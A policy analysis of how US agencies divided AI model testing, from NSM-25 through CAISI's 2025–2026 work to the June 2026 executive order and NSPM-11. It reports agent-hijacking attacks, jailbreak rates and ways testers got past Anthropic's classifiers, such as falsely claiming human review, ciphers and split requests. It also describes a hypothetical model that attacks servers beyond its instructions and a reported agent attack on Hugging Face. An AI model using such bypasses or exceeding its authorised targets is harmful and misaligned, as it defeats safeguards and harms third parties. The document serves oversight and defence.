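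### What section 3.3 left open

NSM-25 set no procedure for resolving disagreements between AISI and the NSA. Under the 1989 memorandum between NIST and the NSA, either agency could escalate a dispute after 60 days, and neither could act until it was settled. NSM-25 did not restore that veto, and its absence favoured AISI because the NSA could not stop an unclassified test by objecting to it. But the two could easily have reached different conclusions about the same model, and section 3.3 does not specify whose conclusion AISI should pass on. National Security Council staff would presumably have stepped in.

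The division of labour only partly covered loss of control, the risk that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. AISI's list included autonomous malicious behaviour, but the classified assignments covered only cyber, nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological risks. The NSA knows a great deal about how intruders hide in networks and survive attempts to remove them. That knowledge would help in judging whether a model could do the same, but nobody was assigned to combine it with AISI's tests. Section 3.3 also assigns nobody to respond if a model escapes control during a test.

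The section ordered AISI to build an "enduring capability" but provided no money for it, since only Congress can do that. AISI also had no law of its own. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026) says that the committee approved a bill in 2024 to authorise a similar centre. In January 2026 the committee was still describing what that bill would do.

The fourth problem was that section 3.3 provides neither clearances for AISI's staff nor secure rooms, although AISI was supposed to coordinate with agencies that did classified work. A later section tells the departments of State, Defense, Justice, Energy and Homeland Security, along with the intelligence agencies, to revise their hiring policies and to use faster clearance procedures where appropriate. The list does not include the Commerce Department, to which AISI belonged.

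All the deadlines in section 3.3 fell after Trump took office on 20 January 2025. The officials who wrote the division of labour could start the work, but his administration would decide how strictly to keep to the deadlines.

### The TRAINS Taskforce

The main thing the Biden administration managed to set up in time was a group in which the evaluators could meet. On 20 November 2024 AISI announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, with itself as chair. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members:

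- the Defense Department, with its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and the NSA
- the Energy Department, with ten national laboratories
- Homeland Security, with CISA
- the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency

The NSA thus joined as part of the Department of Defense, and Defense One's *NIST sets up new task force on AI and national security* (2024) describes its membership the same way. NIST's list does not mention the NSA's AI Security Center, although Biden had assigned the classified cyber tests to that centre a month earlier. Pacific Northwest was one of the ten laboratories, according to its own announcement (PNNL, 2024).

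The members were to develop methods and benchmarks together, assess risks jointly and run red-teaming exercises, in which testers act as attackers. The subjects included nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Each member would contribute its own experts, equipment and resources. This could avoid much duplicated work. For example, if the NSA and AISI design one set of cyber tasks together, they can run it in both an ordinary office and a classified facility and compare the results.

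AISI's formal position was stronger than NIST's had been in the evenly divided working group of 1989, since AISI held the chair and the NSA was now one of several members. However, the announcement gave the chair no budget and no power to order a member to test anything. The chair could call meetings and propose work, but depended on the goodwill of much larger agencies that held the secrets. The formal rules may also be a poor guide to who had influence, since the NSA's flawed random-number generator, Dual_EC_DRBG, had become a NIST standard without any use of the formal veto.

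The taskforce continued after the change of administration. By May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies, according to NIST, which did not name the new ones.

### New instructions in 2025

The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced the change from AISI to CAISI on 3 June and left most of the 2024 division of labour in place.

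The institute's priorities did change. Lutnick complained that others had used national security to justify "censorship and regulations", and the new list of tasks omits civil rights and autonomous behaviour. CAISI was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks"; the Department of Commerce's examples are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The wording allows for other risks, and NSM-25 was still in force, so CAISI could have continued testing for loss of control. But loss of control had been the least developed part of the 2024 plan, and Lutnick had now stopped mentioning it.

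In exchange CAISI took on the study of foreign AI, which brought it closer to the work of the intelligence agencies.

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) followed on 23 July. It recommends several kinds of work for CAISI that involve security agencies:

- It should lead evaluations of frontier models for national security risks, together with developers and with agencies that have expertise in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons.
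- It should lead assessments of adversaries' AI systems in critical infrastructure and the wider economy, in collaboration with national security agencies.
- It should build and update evaluations with those agencies and with research institutions. This recommendation appears twice in identical words, once under frontier models and once under biosecurity.
- It should help write technical standards for high-security data centres with NIST, the Defense Department, the National Security Council and the intelligence community, as the House Science Committee summarises the task.
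- It should help collect intelligence on foreign AI projects, according to the same summary. This is an unusual job for part of a standards agency, and the other participants include the intelligence community itself.

Cybersecurity Dive reported that CAISI was also to help the AI and cybersecurity industries include AI in the standards and equipment of incident response teams, while CISA updated its instructions for responders. Steptoe, a law firm, quotes an instruction for CAISI to study Chinese models for agreement with "Chinese Communist Party talking points" and to publish the results as appropriate. Steptoe also notes that CAISI cannot issue regulations, though its findings could lead other agencies to do so.

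The plan complicated the 2024 division of labour in at least one field, nuclear risk. Under NSM-25, Energy led the assessment of nuclear risk, in close coordination with AISI and the NSA. The plan put CAISI in charge of evaluating national security risks in general, including nuclear weapons, with other agencies as collaborators. The two presidential documents therefore gave Energy different roles, though officials could reconcile them in practice by letting CAISI organise the evaluation of a model while Energy ran the nuclear part.

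The plan's recommendations on evaluating models had no deadlines and mentioned "national security agencies" and the intelligence community without naming the NSA. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, Bullock (2025) was enthusiastic about these recommendations but wrote that the plan's value would depend on later executive orders and on what the agencies did.

### The agreements of May 2026

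On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in a notice that the government later removed. MeriTalk reported that CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to match the new administration's priorities. CAISI could now examine models from five major developers before release, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

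The agreements addressed two weaknesses of the 2024 plan by supporting testing in classified environments and letting evaluators from other agencies take part. The TRAINS Taskforce gives these evaluators a regular channel for feedback. Without such terms, a company that had agreed to show NIST an unreleased model would not necessarily have agreed to show it to the NSA. A single agreement with CAISI could now let specialists from several agencies test a model without the company having to negotiate with each agency.

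Classified testing is difficult because the developer wants to protect its weights and the government wants to protect questions that may reveal what it knows about a weapon or a foreign hacking group. The company may see the questions if the model stays on its computers, but it has to trust the government facility with the weights if the model moves there. CAISI had begun work in March with OpenMined, a non-profit organisation, on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). Such methods might eventually ease the problem, but there is no sign that anyone had used them for classified tests of a frontier model.

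NIST reported at the time that more than 40 evaluations had been completed, which shows that the voluntary system was busy. The total is much weaker evidence of cooperation between agencies, because NIST did not report how many of the evaluations used classified information or had an NSA evaluator present. It also seems to combine tests before and after release, and it could include short checks as well as long studies.

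### Two evaluations of DeepSeek

CAISI's published work on Chinese models is easier to judge. In September 2025 it compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some private. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports the main results:

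| What CAISI measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Software engineering and cyber tasks | The best American model solved over 20% more than the best DeepSeek model |
| Cost at a similar level of performance | One American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1, across 13 benchmarks |
| Agent hijacking | Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as American frontier models |
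| Jailbreaking with a common technique | R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models |
| Inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many |

In a hijacking attack, someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as a web page, so that the agent abandons its user's task. In a CAISI simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. Jailbreaking means phrasing a request so that the model answers it when it would normally refuse.

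CAISI ran DeepSeek's downloadable weights itself instead of using the company's online service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. This is a sensible way to test what a company gets when it installs the model. But the weights of GPT-5 and Opus 4 aren't public, so CAISI presumably reached those models through their developers' services, which can add filters. Part of the difference in jailbreaking could therefore come from the services rather than the models.

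The measurements support a security warning for anyone who builds agents on these DeepSeek models. Lutnick concluded more broadly that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted", but the measurements do not show that every use of foreign AI is dangerous.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), which covers a later model, explains its methods more fully. CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields and chose the overall set in advance so that it could not pick benchmarks that gave a convenient answer. It puts V4 about eight months behind the frontier, while DeepSeek's own figures put the model level with American models about two months old.

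| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber: CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Software: PortBench | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Software: SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Science: GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Mathematics: OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% |

To combine such scores, CAISI borrowed item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who have answered questions of different difficulty. Each model *i* gets an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is then

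pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI found the values that best fit all the results, giving equal weight to each of the five fields. It then converted the abilities to a scale on which each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 scored 800. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 12, so on a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

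The overall score does not show how much V4's relative performance varied by field. V4 was close to the American models in science and mathematics but far behind on the cyber benchmark, a set of 285 difficult hacking challenges. The cyber result matters most to a security agency but is one of the less certain results, because CAISI estimated V4's score from a subset of the challenges.

DeepSeek V4 did better on price, costing less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI considered GPT-5.4 mini the only American model that made a fair comparison. The result was less flattering to American companies than the 2025 finding, and CAISI published it as a main result. Evidently, a civilian institute under political pressure to show American dominance could still report evidence against it.

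As far as is publicly known, security agencies played at most a small part in either study. Some of the private benchmarks of 2025 came from CAISI's work with universities and "other federal agencies", which NIST did not name. The cyber challenges for V4 came from a platform at Arizona State University, and CAISI built PortBench, which tests how well a model can rewrite software tools in another programming language. Neither published summary draws openly on intelligence about what the Chinese government might do with the models. Another CAISI study found that the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 percent of the Communist Party's talking points in Chinese and 7 percent in English (NIST). Anyone with the model and a list of questions could make a similar measurement.

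### Testing the defences of OpenAI and Anthropic

CAISI worked with American developers to look for weaknesses that the companies could repair. In July 2025 it examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer and visit websites for its user. Early access helped CAISI's team understand the design, and the team later attacked the released version.

The team found two new vulnerabilities. At first it thought other protections made them impossible to exploit, but when it combined them with an agent hijacking attack, the attack succeeded about half the time. In some circumstances, an attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent was using in that session and impersonated the user on any website where the user had logged in. CAISI used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says CAISI reported the attacks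 immediately and the company fixed them within one business day.

CAISI, a government body, had found unpublished flaws in a commercial product, but the exemption for security research probably meant that it did not have to go through the equities process, in which notifying other agencies could alone have taken as long as the repair. It also helped that the flaws were in the product of the company that had invited the test, because a flaw in someone else's software would have involved a vendor that had no agreement with CAISI.

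CAISI worked with Anthropic to test the Constitutional Classifiers, separate programs that monitor a model's conversations and block dangerous ones. Evaluators tested several versions before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and continued afterwards. Anthropic gave them models with protection ranging from none to full, so they could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against stronger defences. It also showed them internal design documents and the classifiers' scores as they worked.

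Testers found that a request could get past the classifiers if it falsely claimed that a human had already reviewed it. Other attacks used ciphers or broke a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces. One attack worked across many requests, which led Anthropic to redesign the system instead of fixing only the flaw it exploited. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives no success rates and does not separate CAISI's discoveries from those of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Both companies had an interest in presenting the cooperation as a success, but the flaws they admitted to were embarrassing enough to make their accounts believable.

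Neither company mentions the NSA or any other American security agency. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) names only one government partner, UK AISI. So in the best-documented joint testing of this period, the American civilian institute worked with a foreign civilian institute. NSA specialists may have given advice through TRAINS, but nobody has published evidence that they did.

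### How much of the 2024 plan the agencies carried out

Energy's involvement is easier to trace than the NSA's. NNSA worked with Anthropic on a classifier that detects attempts to use Claude for nuclear weapons work. Anthropic has applied it to real conversations, reports that early results are good, and planned to share the approach with other developers through an industry body. Anthropic also thanked Energy's national laboratories. The government supplied knowledge that Anthropic could not get elsewhere, and Anthropic used it to build a working safeguard. It is unclear whether NSM-25 led to this collaboration, since a developer and NNSA could have cooperated without it.

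For most of the other tasks the public cannot tell what happened.

| Task in the 2024 plan | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| Test two models before release | By December 2024, AISI and UK AISI had published pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 |
| Classified cyber tests at the NSA | NSA membership of TRAINS; no published results or confirmation that the tests were ready on time |
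| Nuclear and radiological tests at Energy | The classifier built with Anthropic; no published evaluation of a model |
| Roadmap for classified chemical and biological tests | None published |
| Sharing of results with AISI within 30 days | No published figures |
| Annual reports to the President | None published |

The civilian half of the division seems to have worked reasonably well. The institute had no legal power to compel companies, yet they gave it unusual access and fixed the problems it found, so they must have thought the tests worth their time, if only for the goodwill. The institute also remained industry's main contact under two administrations with quite different views of AI safety.

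There is too little evidence to judge the classified half of the work. The NSA may have completed its cyber tests and kept the results secret because publishing them could help attackers. It may also have missed its deadline, or its results may never have reached the people at NIST who were supposed to warn developers. The agreements of May 2026 needed classified terms, which suggests that the earlier arrangements for such tests were incomplete but does not prove that no tests took place.

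The NSA could have kept its testing methods secret, including its test questions, and still disclosed how many models it had tested by a given date or how often it had met the 30-day limit. Nuclear weapons design is at least as sensitive as hacking, yet Anthropic was able to announce that NNSA had helped it and describe the result in general terms.

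## The June 2026 orders that gave the NSA the deciding role

In the first week of June 2026, President Trump replaced the 2024 division of labour with two directives, neither of which gives NIST a leading role. Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June, created a procedure for judging whether a new AI model is dangerously good at hacking and lets the NSA Director decide. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), signed on 5 June, rescinded Biden's NSM-25 and gave the NSA further work with AI companies and on testing methods. The order deals largely with models that companies plan to release, while the memorandum is mostly about AI that the armed forces and intelligence agencies use.

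### Section 3 of the executive order

Section 3 gives two jobs to the Treasury, the War Department (through the NSA Director) and Homeland Security (through the Director of CISA). By 1 August they had to develop a "classified benchmarking process" to measure AI models' cyber capabilities, with a threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. They also had to work with developers to design a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to such models. For both jobs they had to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser and the Director of NIST, and coordinate with other agencies "as appropriate".

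The order's text in the Federal Register gives the three departments equal status. The Congressional Research Service's list of tasks puts the lead agency first, which is the NSA for the benchmark and the Treasury for the framework under which companies disclose their models. The list is probably a good guide to who does the work, since the Treasury has little experience of testing hacking tools. The order has no procedure for settling a disagreement among the three.

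The order gives decisions about particular models to the NSA alone. Straight after the instruction to set a threshold, it has the NSA Director make "such a determination". He must consult the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the Director of CISA and, as appropriate, others in the War Department. The Treasury and NIST are not on the list. NIST can therefore comment on how the benchmark works, but it has no stated part in these decisions.

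The wording leaves some doubt about whether the Director rules on each model or sets the threshold, which is the subject of the preceding sentence. Commentators, including Hickok (2026) in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, generally assume that he rules on each model. The framework supports this reading because it lets developers ask the government whether their model qualifies, so someone has to decide on individual models. Under either reading, the Director makes the decision and the other agencies can only advise.

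A developer can refuse to take part but can't stop the NSA from labelling its model. "You can't decline the label," complained Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, in a post quoted in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). But the NSA can't benchmark a model it can't use, so a developer that withheld access would normally avoid the label until release. The benchmark isn't limited to American models, so the NSA could also assess a Chinese model whose weights are public, though labelling it would achieve little because there would be no early access left to arrange.

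The framework lets the developer of a qualifying model give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". Trump rejected an earlier draft, which allowed 90 days, hours before he was due to sign it. His adviser David Sacks welcomed the shorter period because companies could comply without delaying their releases. The period ends when trusted partners get the model, so press reports are mistaken when they describe it, as they often do, as a review before public release, according to Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026). The order doesn't define these partners beyond requiring that developers and the government choose them together, and it doesn't limit how long they may have the model before everyone else does.

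Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit, but the government keeps its powers under other laws. That summer, an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). A company deciding whether to join a voluntary framework would probably consider this.

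Section 2 also uses the covered frontier model label, but to widen access to the models. It requires CISA to help state and local authorities and operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The order therefore restricts the most capable hacking models to a selected group at first, but is also meant to let small hospitals benefit from them. The framework may explain how to do both. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House announced it had met the August deadline but did not disclose the framework's contents.

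### What NSPM-11 adds

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gives the NSA Director a part in five provisions and doesn't mention the Commerce Department or NIST. Trump addressed it to fifteen officials, including the head of the government's personnel office but not the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary's absence from that list proves little on its own, because the NSA Director isn't an addressee either.

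Under Section 4(c), the War Department, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence (DNI) and the NSA, working through its AI Security Center (AISC), had 120 days to develop partnerships with willing companies to help secure American AI. The threats mentioned in the section include malicious distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a cheaper imitation on the answers. The partnerships may include sharing intelligence about threats, vetting employees, protecting data centres and carrying out joint red-team exercises.

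Under section 5(e), the DNI, the War Department and the NSA Director (acting as National Manager) write a joint strategy for managing AI risk, with baseline security practices for the national security enterprise. This term covers the military, the intelligence community and any other agency that uses national security systems or "otherwise serve[s] a national security role".

Section 5(f) requires the DNI and the War Department, acting through the NSA Director, to submit standard methods for testing and evaluating AI for national security. The methods must include ways to verify that high-security systems meet requirements and continue to meet them. Both the strategy and the methods go to White House offices for review before publication. Both were due by 3 October 2026.

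Section 3(f) rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance". This ended other agencies' duty to share safety test results with the civilian institute within 30 days, along with the Energy Department's instructions on nuclear tests and the plan for classified chemical and biological testing. The memorandum doesn't replace any of these, though a classified annex due within 90 days might. In *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the White House justifies the rescission by saying that NSM-25 burdened agencies with "ideological mandates", which is not a reason to drop nuclear testing.

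In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz, 2026), two fellows at the Council on Foreign Relations disagreed about how much had changed. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, wrote that Biden had routed the testing of frontier models through NIST and that Trump was bringing it in-house. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, saw "more continuity than change". They were partly discussing different things, since Horowitz was mainly interested in who is accountable for military AI, where both presidents relied on human commanders. On testing, Nguyen is closer to the truth, although NSM-25 had already given the NSA classified cyber tests and let agencies judge the models they meant to buy. Trump kept those tests but removed the instructions that connected them to NIST.

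The memorandum also makes the War Department an awkward partner for some companies. Section 3(b) requires the department to end contracts with firms that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, including a ban on companies disabling or changing a military AI system without the government's approval. The Pentagon had already declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop limits on the use of its model in autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Agencies can make an exception of up to a year for testing or for sharing intelligence about threats. Still, a developer in a contract dispute with the War Department may hesitate to give unreleased models to the NSA, which is part of that department, whereas CAISI is part of Commerce and has no such contracts to cancel.

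### Who leads, who coordinates and who is consulted

The 2026 roles come from section 3 of the order and from NSPM-11. The last column gives the nearest equivalent in NSM-25.

| Task | Leads | Coordinates | Consulted | In 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified cyber benchmark and threshold | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Other agencies, as appropriate | National Cyber Director, science adviser, NIST | NSA built classified cyber tests in coordination with AISI; no threshold |
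| Decision that a model is covered | NSA Director | None named | National Cyber Director, science adviser, CISA, others in the War Department | No such decision |
| Voluntary framework for early access | Treasury, NSA and CISA, with developers | Other agencies, as appropriate | National Cyber Director, science adviser, NIST | AISI was the main contact for voluntary testing |
| Security partnerships with companies | War, Energy, DNI and NSA | All agencies, "when practicable" | Science adviser | No equivalent in section 3.3 |
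| Joint risk strategy and baseline practices | DNI, War and NSA | Homeland Security, Energy, Treasury | None named | AISI wrote guidance, but for developers |
| Standard testing methods | War, through NSA, and DNI | None named | None named | AISI and each testing agency developed their own |
| Chemical and biological tests | Nobody | | | Energy, Homeland Security and AISI |
| Nuclear and radiological tests | Nobody | | | Energy, in coordination with AISI and NSA |

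NIST went from leading the unclassified half of the work to being one of three advisers on the cyber benchmark. The NSA gained roles in six rows of the table but decides alone in only one.

### Where the roles overlap

CAISI kept its position as industry's main contact when Trump rescinded NSM-25, because that position also rested on Commerce Secretary Lutnick's 2025 announcement. But an announcement by one department gives it little authority to keep other departments away from those companies, and in section 4(c) the president instructed the NSA to approach them.

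In principle, the NSA visits a developer to protect its models and CAISI visits to measure them, but their work can overlap in AI red-teaming. That term covers both trying to steal a model's weights and trying to trick the model into writing malware. If the NSA does the second, it may repeat a test that CAISI has just run.

Section 4(c) ends with an instruction meant to prevent this. Agencies must "coordinate and deconflict engagements with industry partners when practicable". Deconflicting means keeping activities from interfering with each other, and the memorandum uses "agencies" for all executive departments, so the duty should apply between the NSA and CAISI too. The words "when practicable" weaken it considerably, because an agency in a hurry can decide that coordination isn't practicable, and the memorandum appoints nobody to challenge that decision. Secrecy will often be a reason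 not to coordinate. If an NSA exercise imitates a foreign hacking group that the agency is watching, its team may be unable to explain the visit to colleagues at CAISI who lack the clearance. The 1989 memorandum between NIST and the NSA had the opposite fault, since neither agency could act until both agreed.

The standard testing methods in section 5(f) overlap with NIST's work on measurement. They apply to national security, so on paper they leave civilian AI to NIST. But an army logistics office and a civilian benefits office may use the same commercial model. If the two agencies measure its resistance to hijacking differently, it may pass one test and fail the other. The definition of the national security enterprise is also loose enough that it might include CAISI, which tests models for national security risks.

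NSPM-12, which Trump signed a week later, makes NIST's cybersecurity standards the default for national security systems, so a NIST standard could apply to a system that the NSA has tested by its own method. Section 3(c) of NSPM-11 requires the Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget office to keep their policy on the use of AI as consistent as possible with civilian rules, but Section 5(f) has no similar instruction to limit conflicts between NIST's standards and the NSA's tests.

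### What the cyber threshold misses

The benchmark measures only cyber capability. A model that could help someone make a pathogen more dangerous would fall below the threshold if it were poor at hacking. In April 2026, OpenAI restricted access to GPT-Rosalind, a life sciences model, because of biosecurity concerns, according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026). The order would treat such a model like any other unless its cyber capability reached the threshold.

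CAISI can still test for biological and chemical dangers under its 2025 instructions, and the Energy Department's laboratories still have their expertise. But no public text specifies who carries out the classified tests, sets a biological threshold, decides that a model has passed it, or asks the developer for time to respond.

There is good reason to set the first threshold for cyber capability, which is easier to test than biological risk. According to Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), whether a model can exploit a flaw is a fairly objective matter, because the attack either works or fails. Whether it could help build a biological weapon is much harder to establish, since nobody can ethically run the full experiment. However, deciding what level of hacking ability is dangerous still requires judgement about how many flaws the model must exploit, how difficult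 they must be and how much help it may have. The difficulty of measuring biological risk is also a reason to assign somebody to work on it. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* proposes a mandatory, comprehensive evaluation of whether a model is safe to release, which would continue after release.

Loss of control has more support in the texts, but only for AI that the government adopts. NSPM-11 requires these systems to be steerable, meaning people can shape their behaviour towards given objectives, and controllable, meaning people can monitor and correct them. Agencies must also prioritise research on both. None of this applies to a model that the national security agencies don't buy, or to one that misbehaves while its developer is still training it. In October, the NSA (2026), with NIST's centre and CISA, announced guidance on AI incidents that addresses part of this gap.

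### One model under both arrangements

Suppose a developer has just trained a model that finds and exploits software flaws better than most professionals. It also gives a biology student some useful help with a dangerous pathogen, though far from a complete recipe. The model tends to exceed its instructions, and when a tester asks it to break into one server, it sometimes attacks nearby servers too.

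Under the 2024 arrangement, the developer would have dealt with AISI, whose tests covered hacking, biological weapons and malicious acts by a model acting on its own. An overzealous attack on an extra server might not have counted as malicious, but AISI's testers would at least have been looking at the model's conduct. The NSA would have run classified cyber tests, while Energy, Homeland Security and AISI were supposed to arrange the classified biological ones. The other agencies would then have sent AISI as much of their results as classification allowed. AISI could have warned the developer about all three problems, but the developer could still have released the model.

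Under the 2026 texts, the developer asks the government whether its model is covered, and the NSA runs the benchmark. If the NSA's Director decides the model is covered, government staff can examine it for up to 30 days. Trusted partners, perhaps a large bank and an operating-system maker, then use it to find and repair flaws in their own software before criminals get a similar model. For hacking ability, this improves on 2024, when a worrying result had no set consequence and defenders had no promised head start.

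The biological help has no bearing on the decision, so if the model had scored slightly lower on hacking, it would not be covered, however much it had helped the student. No agency has to examine biology during the government's 30 days, but one could if the access terms allowed it, because the order doesn't limit that period to cyber tests. CAISI could also do so under its own agreement with the developer.

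The benchmark might also reveal the model's habit of exceeding instructions, if it attacks a machine outside the exercise. The test design determines whether the testers would record that, and it is secret. If the War Department considered buying the model, its evaluators would check whether people can control it and might reject it, but NSPM-11 doesn't require them to tell CAISI or the developer why.

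Three groups of officials could thus each know one fact about the model. The combination is worse than any one of the facts, because a model that is skilled at hacking and picks its own targets can do damage without a malicious user. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) mentions a similar incident that summer, when hundreds of supposedly isolated OpenAI agents coordinated an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. In 2024 AISI was responsible, at least on paper, for collecting such findings, but the 2026 texts assign that job to nobody.

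### The arguments about a secret benchmark

Hickok, a critic of the order who writes for Tech Policy Press, acknowledges that classifying the benchmark keeps adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and can't detect. A realistic test might include a technique that the NSA saw a foreign service use last month, and that service would learn from a published test that it needed to change its methods. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* gives another reason, the head start in both attack and defence that the government gets from early access. That may well be true, but it won't reassure developers who thought they were helping only with defence.

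Hickok objects mainly to the lack of oversight. The order requires no unclassified report to Congress and gives GAO no role. She expects that freedom-of-information requests won't produce the criteria or the results. When the government judges the safety of drugs or cars, it publishes its criteria and leaves records that courts and journalists can eventually examine.

The best reply is that Congress can supervise an agency without an executive order, by demanding classified briefings, asking GAO for an audit or passing a law that requires annual reports. This answers the complaint about Congress fairly well, if Congress makes the effort. But these powers don't help outside experts, who are often the people who find technical mistakes, as Shumow and Ferguson did with Dual_EC_DRBG.

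A few cleared academics could examine the NSA's benchmark without the public seeing it, as outside cryptographers did with Skipjack. They would need to see the scoring and the threshold as well as the tasks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for checks on AI companies, giving qualified third parties secure access to the many safety-relevant details that are legitimately confidential.

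De Mooy, also in Tech Policy Press, accepts that the government should review powerful models and keep some technical details secret. She wants it to publish the rest, citing export control as a precedent. For decades the government has published thresholds such as encryption key length or processor speed, so companies could tell whether the rules applied to them, while officials kept their assessment methods secret. For AI, she would have the government publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review and the standard of evidence. She would also set a time limit for each review, after which the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power. Developers could appeal to a different authority, and the public would get yearly figures on how many models the government had reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided.

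A defender of secrecy could answer that hacking skill can't be counted like the bits in a key, and that a published capability threshold might let a developer train its model to score just below it. Computing power is the obvious countable substitute. An earlier federal threshold was 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training, and the European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵. But De Mooy points out that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed, and that a small amount of further training can add abilities without crossing the threshold. She would therefore use any such number only to decide which models need a closer look. The defender's reply is a good argument against publishing the exact pass mark, but not against publishing the number of reviews or their results, since an adversary can't learn how a test works from knowing that four models failed it.

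The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) focuses more on the quality of the evidence. In it, Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA both helps to set the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch an error. Such an error could delay a harmless model or let a dangerous one through. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, test the models against the classified benchmark. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and AI companies don't pay them. Each would report whether a model exceeds the threshold, or that the result is undetermined, and the NSA Director would still decide.

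The Federation of American Scientists puts the cost at $30–75 million in the first year and $20–50 million a year afterwards, for about 15 to 30 evaluations annually at the start. Even $20 million is twice what NIST's centre received each year for all its work. The best reply to Liu is that the NSA shares the job of writing the benchmark with the Treasury and CISA, and they have to consult NIST. Her assessors would also work under contract to the Defense Department, the NSA's parent department, and a second round of testing would use up part of the 30 days. But drafting the benchmark jointly doesn't help if somebody applies it wrongly to a particular model. A second team that repeats the test has a fair chance of noticing the mistake, even if the Pentagon pays that team.

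The Just Security article *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* identifies the voluntary framework as the order's main flaw, because it can't bind a reckless developer or one that later changes its mind. The other Just Security article, though written for a different purpose, points out that a president can't create a mandatory licence without a law to base it on, and that courts would quickly stop one who tried. The criticism is therefore fair, but it should be directed at Congress. Some developers may still join to get early warning of flaws in their models, or to stay on good terms with the government.

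*AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* warns that willing companies may gain too much. The NSA designates a model by a secret procedure, the developer and the White House choose who may use it, and the order never requires them to give anyone else access. The two could share control of the market for as long as it suits both. But a developer may release its model whenever it likes and usually makes more money with more customers, which probably prevents the worst case. It doesn't help a small security firm whose larger competitor got the model months earlier.

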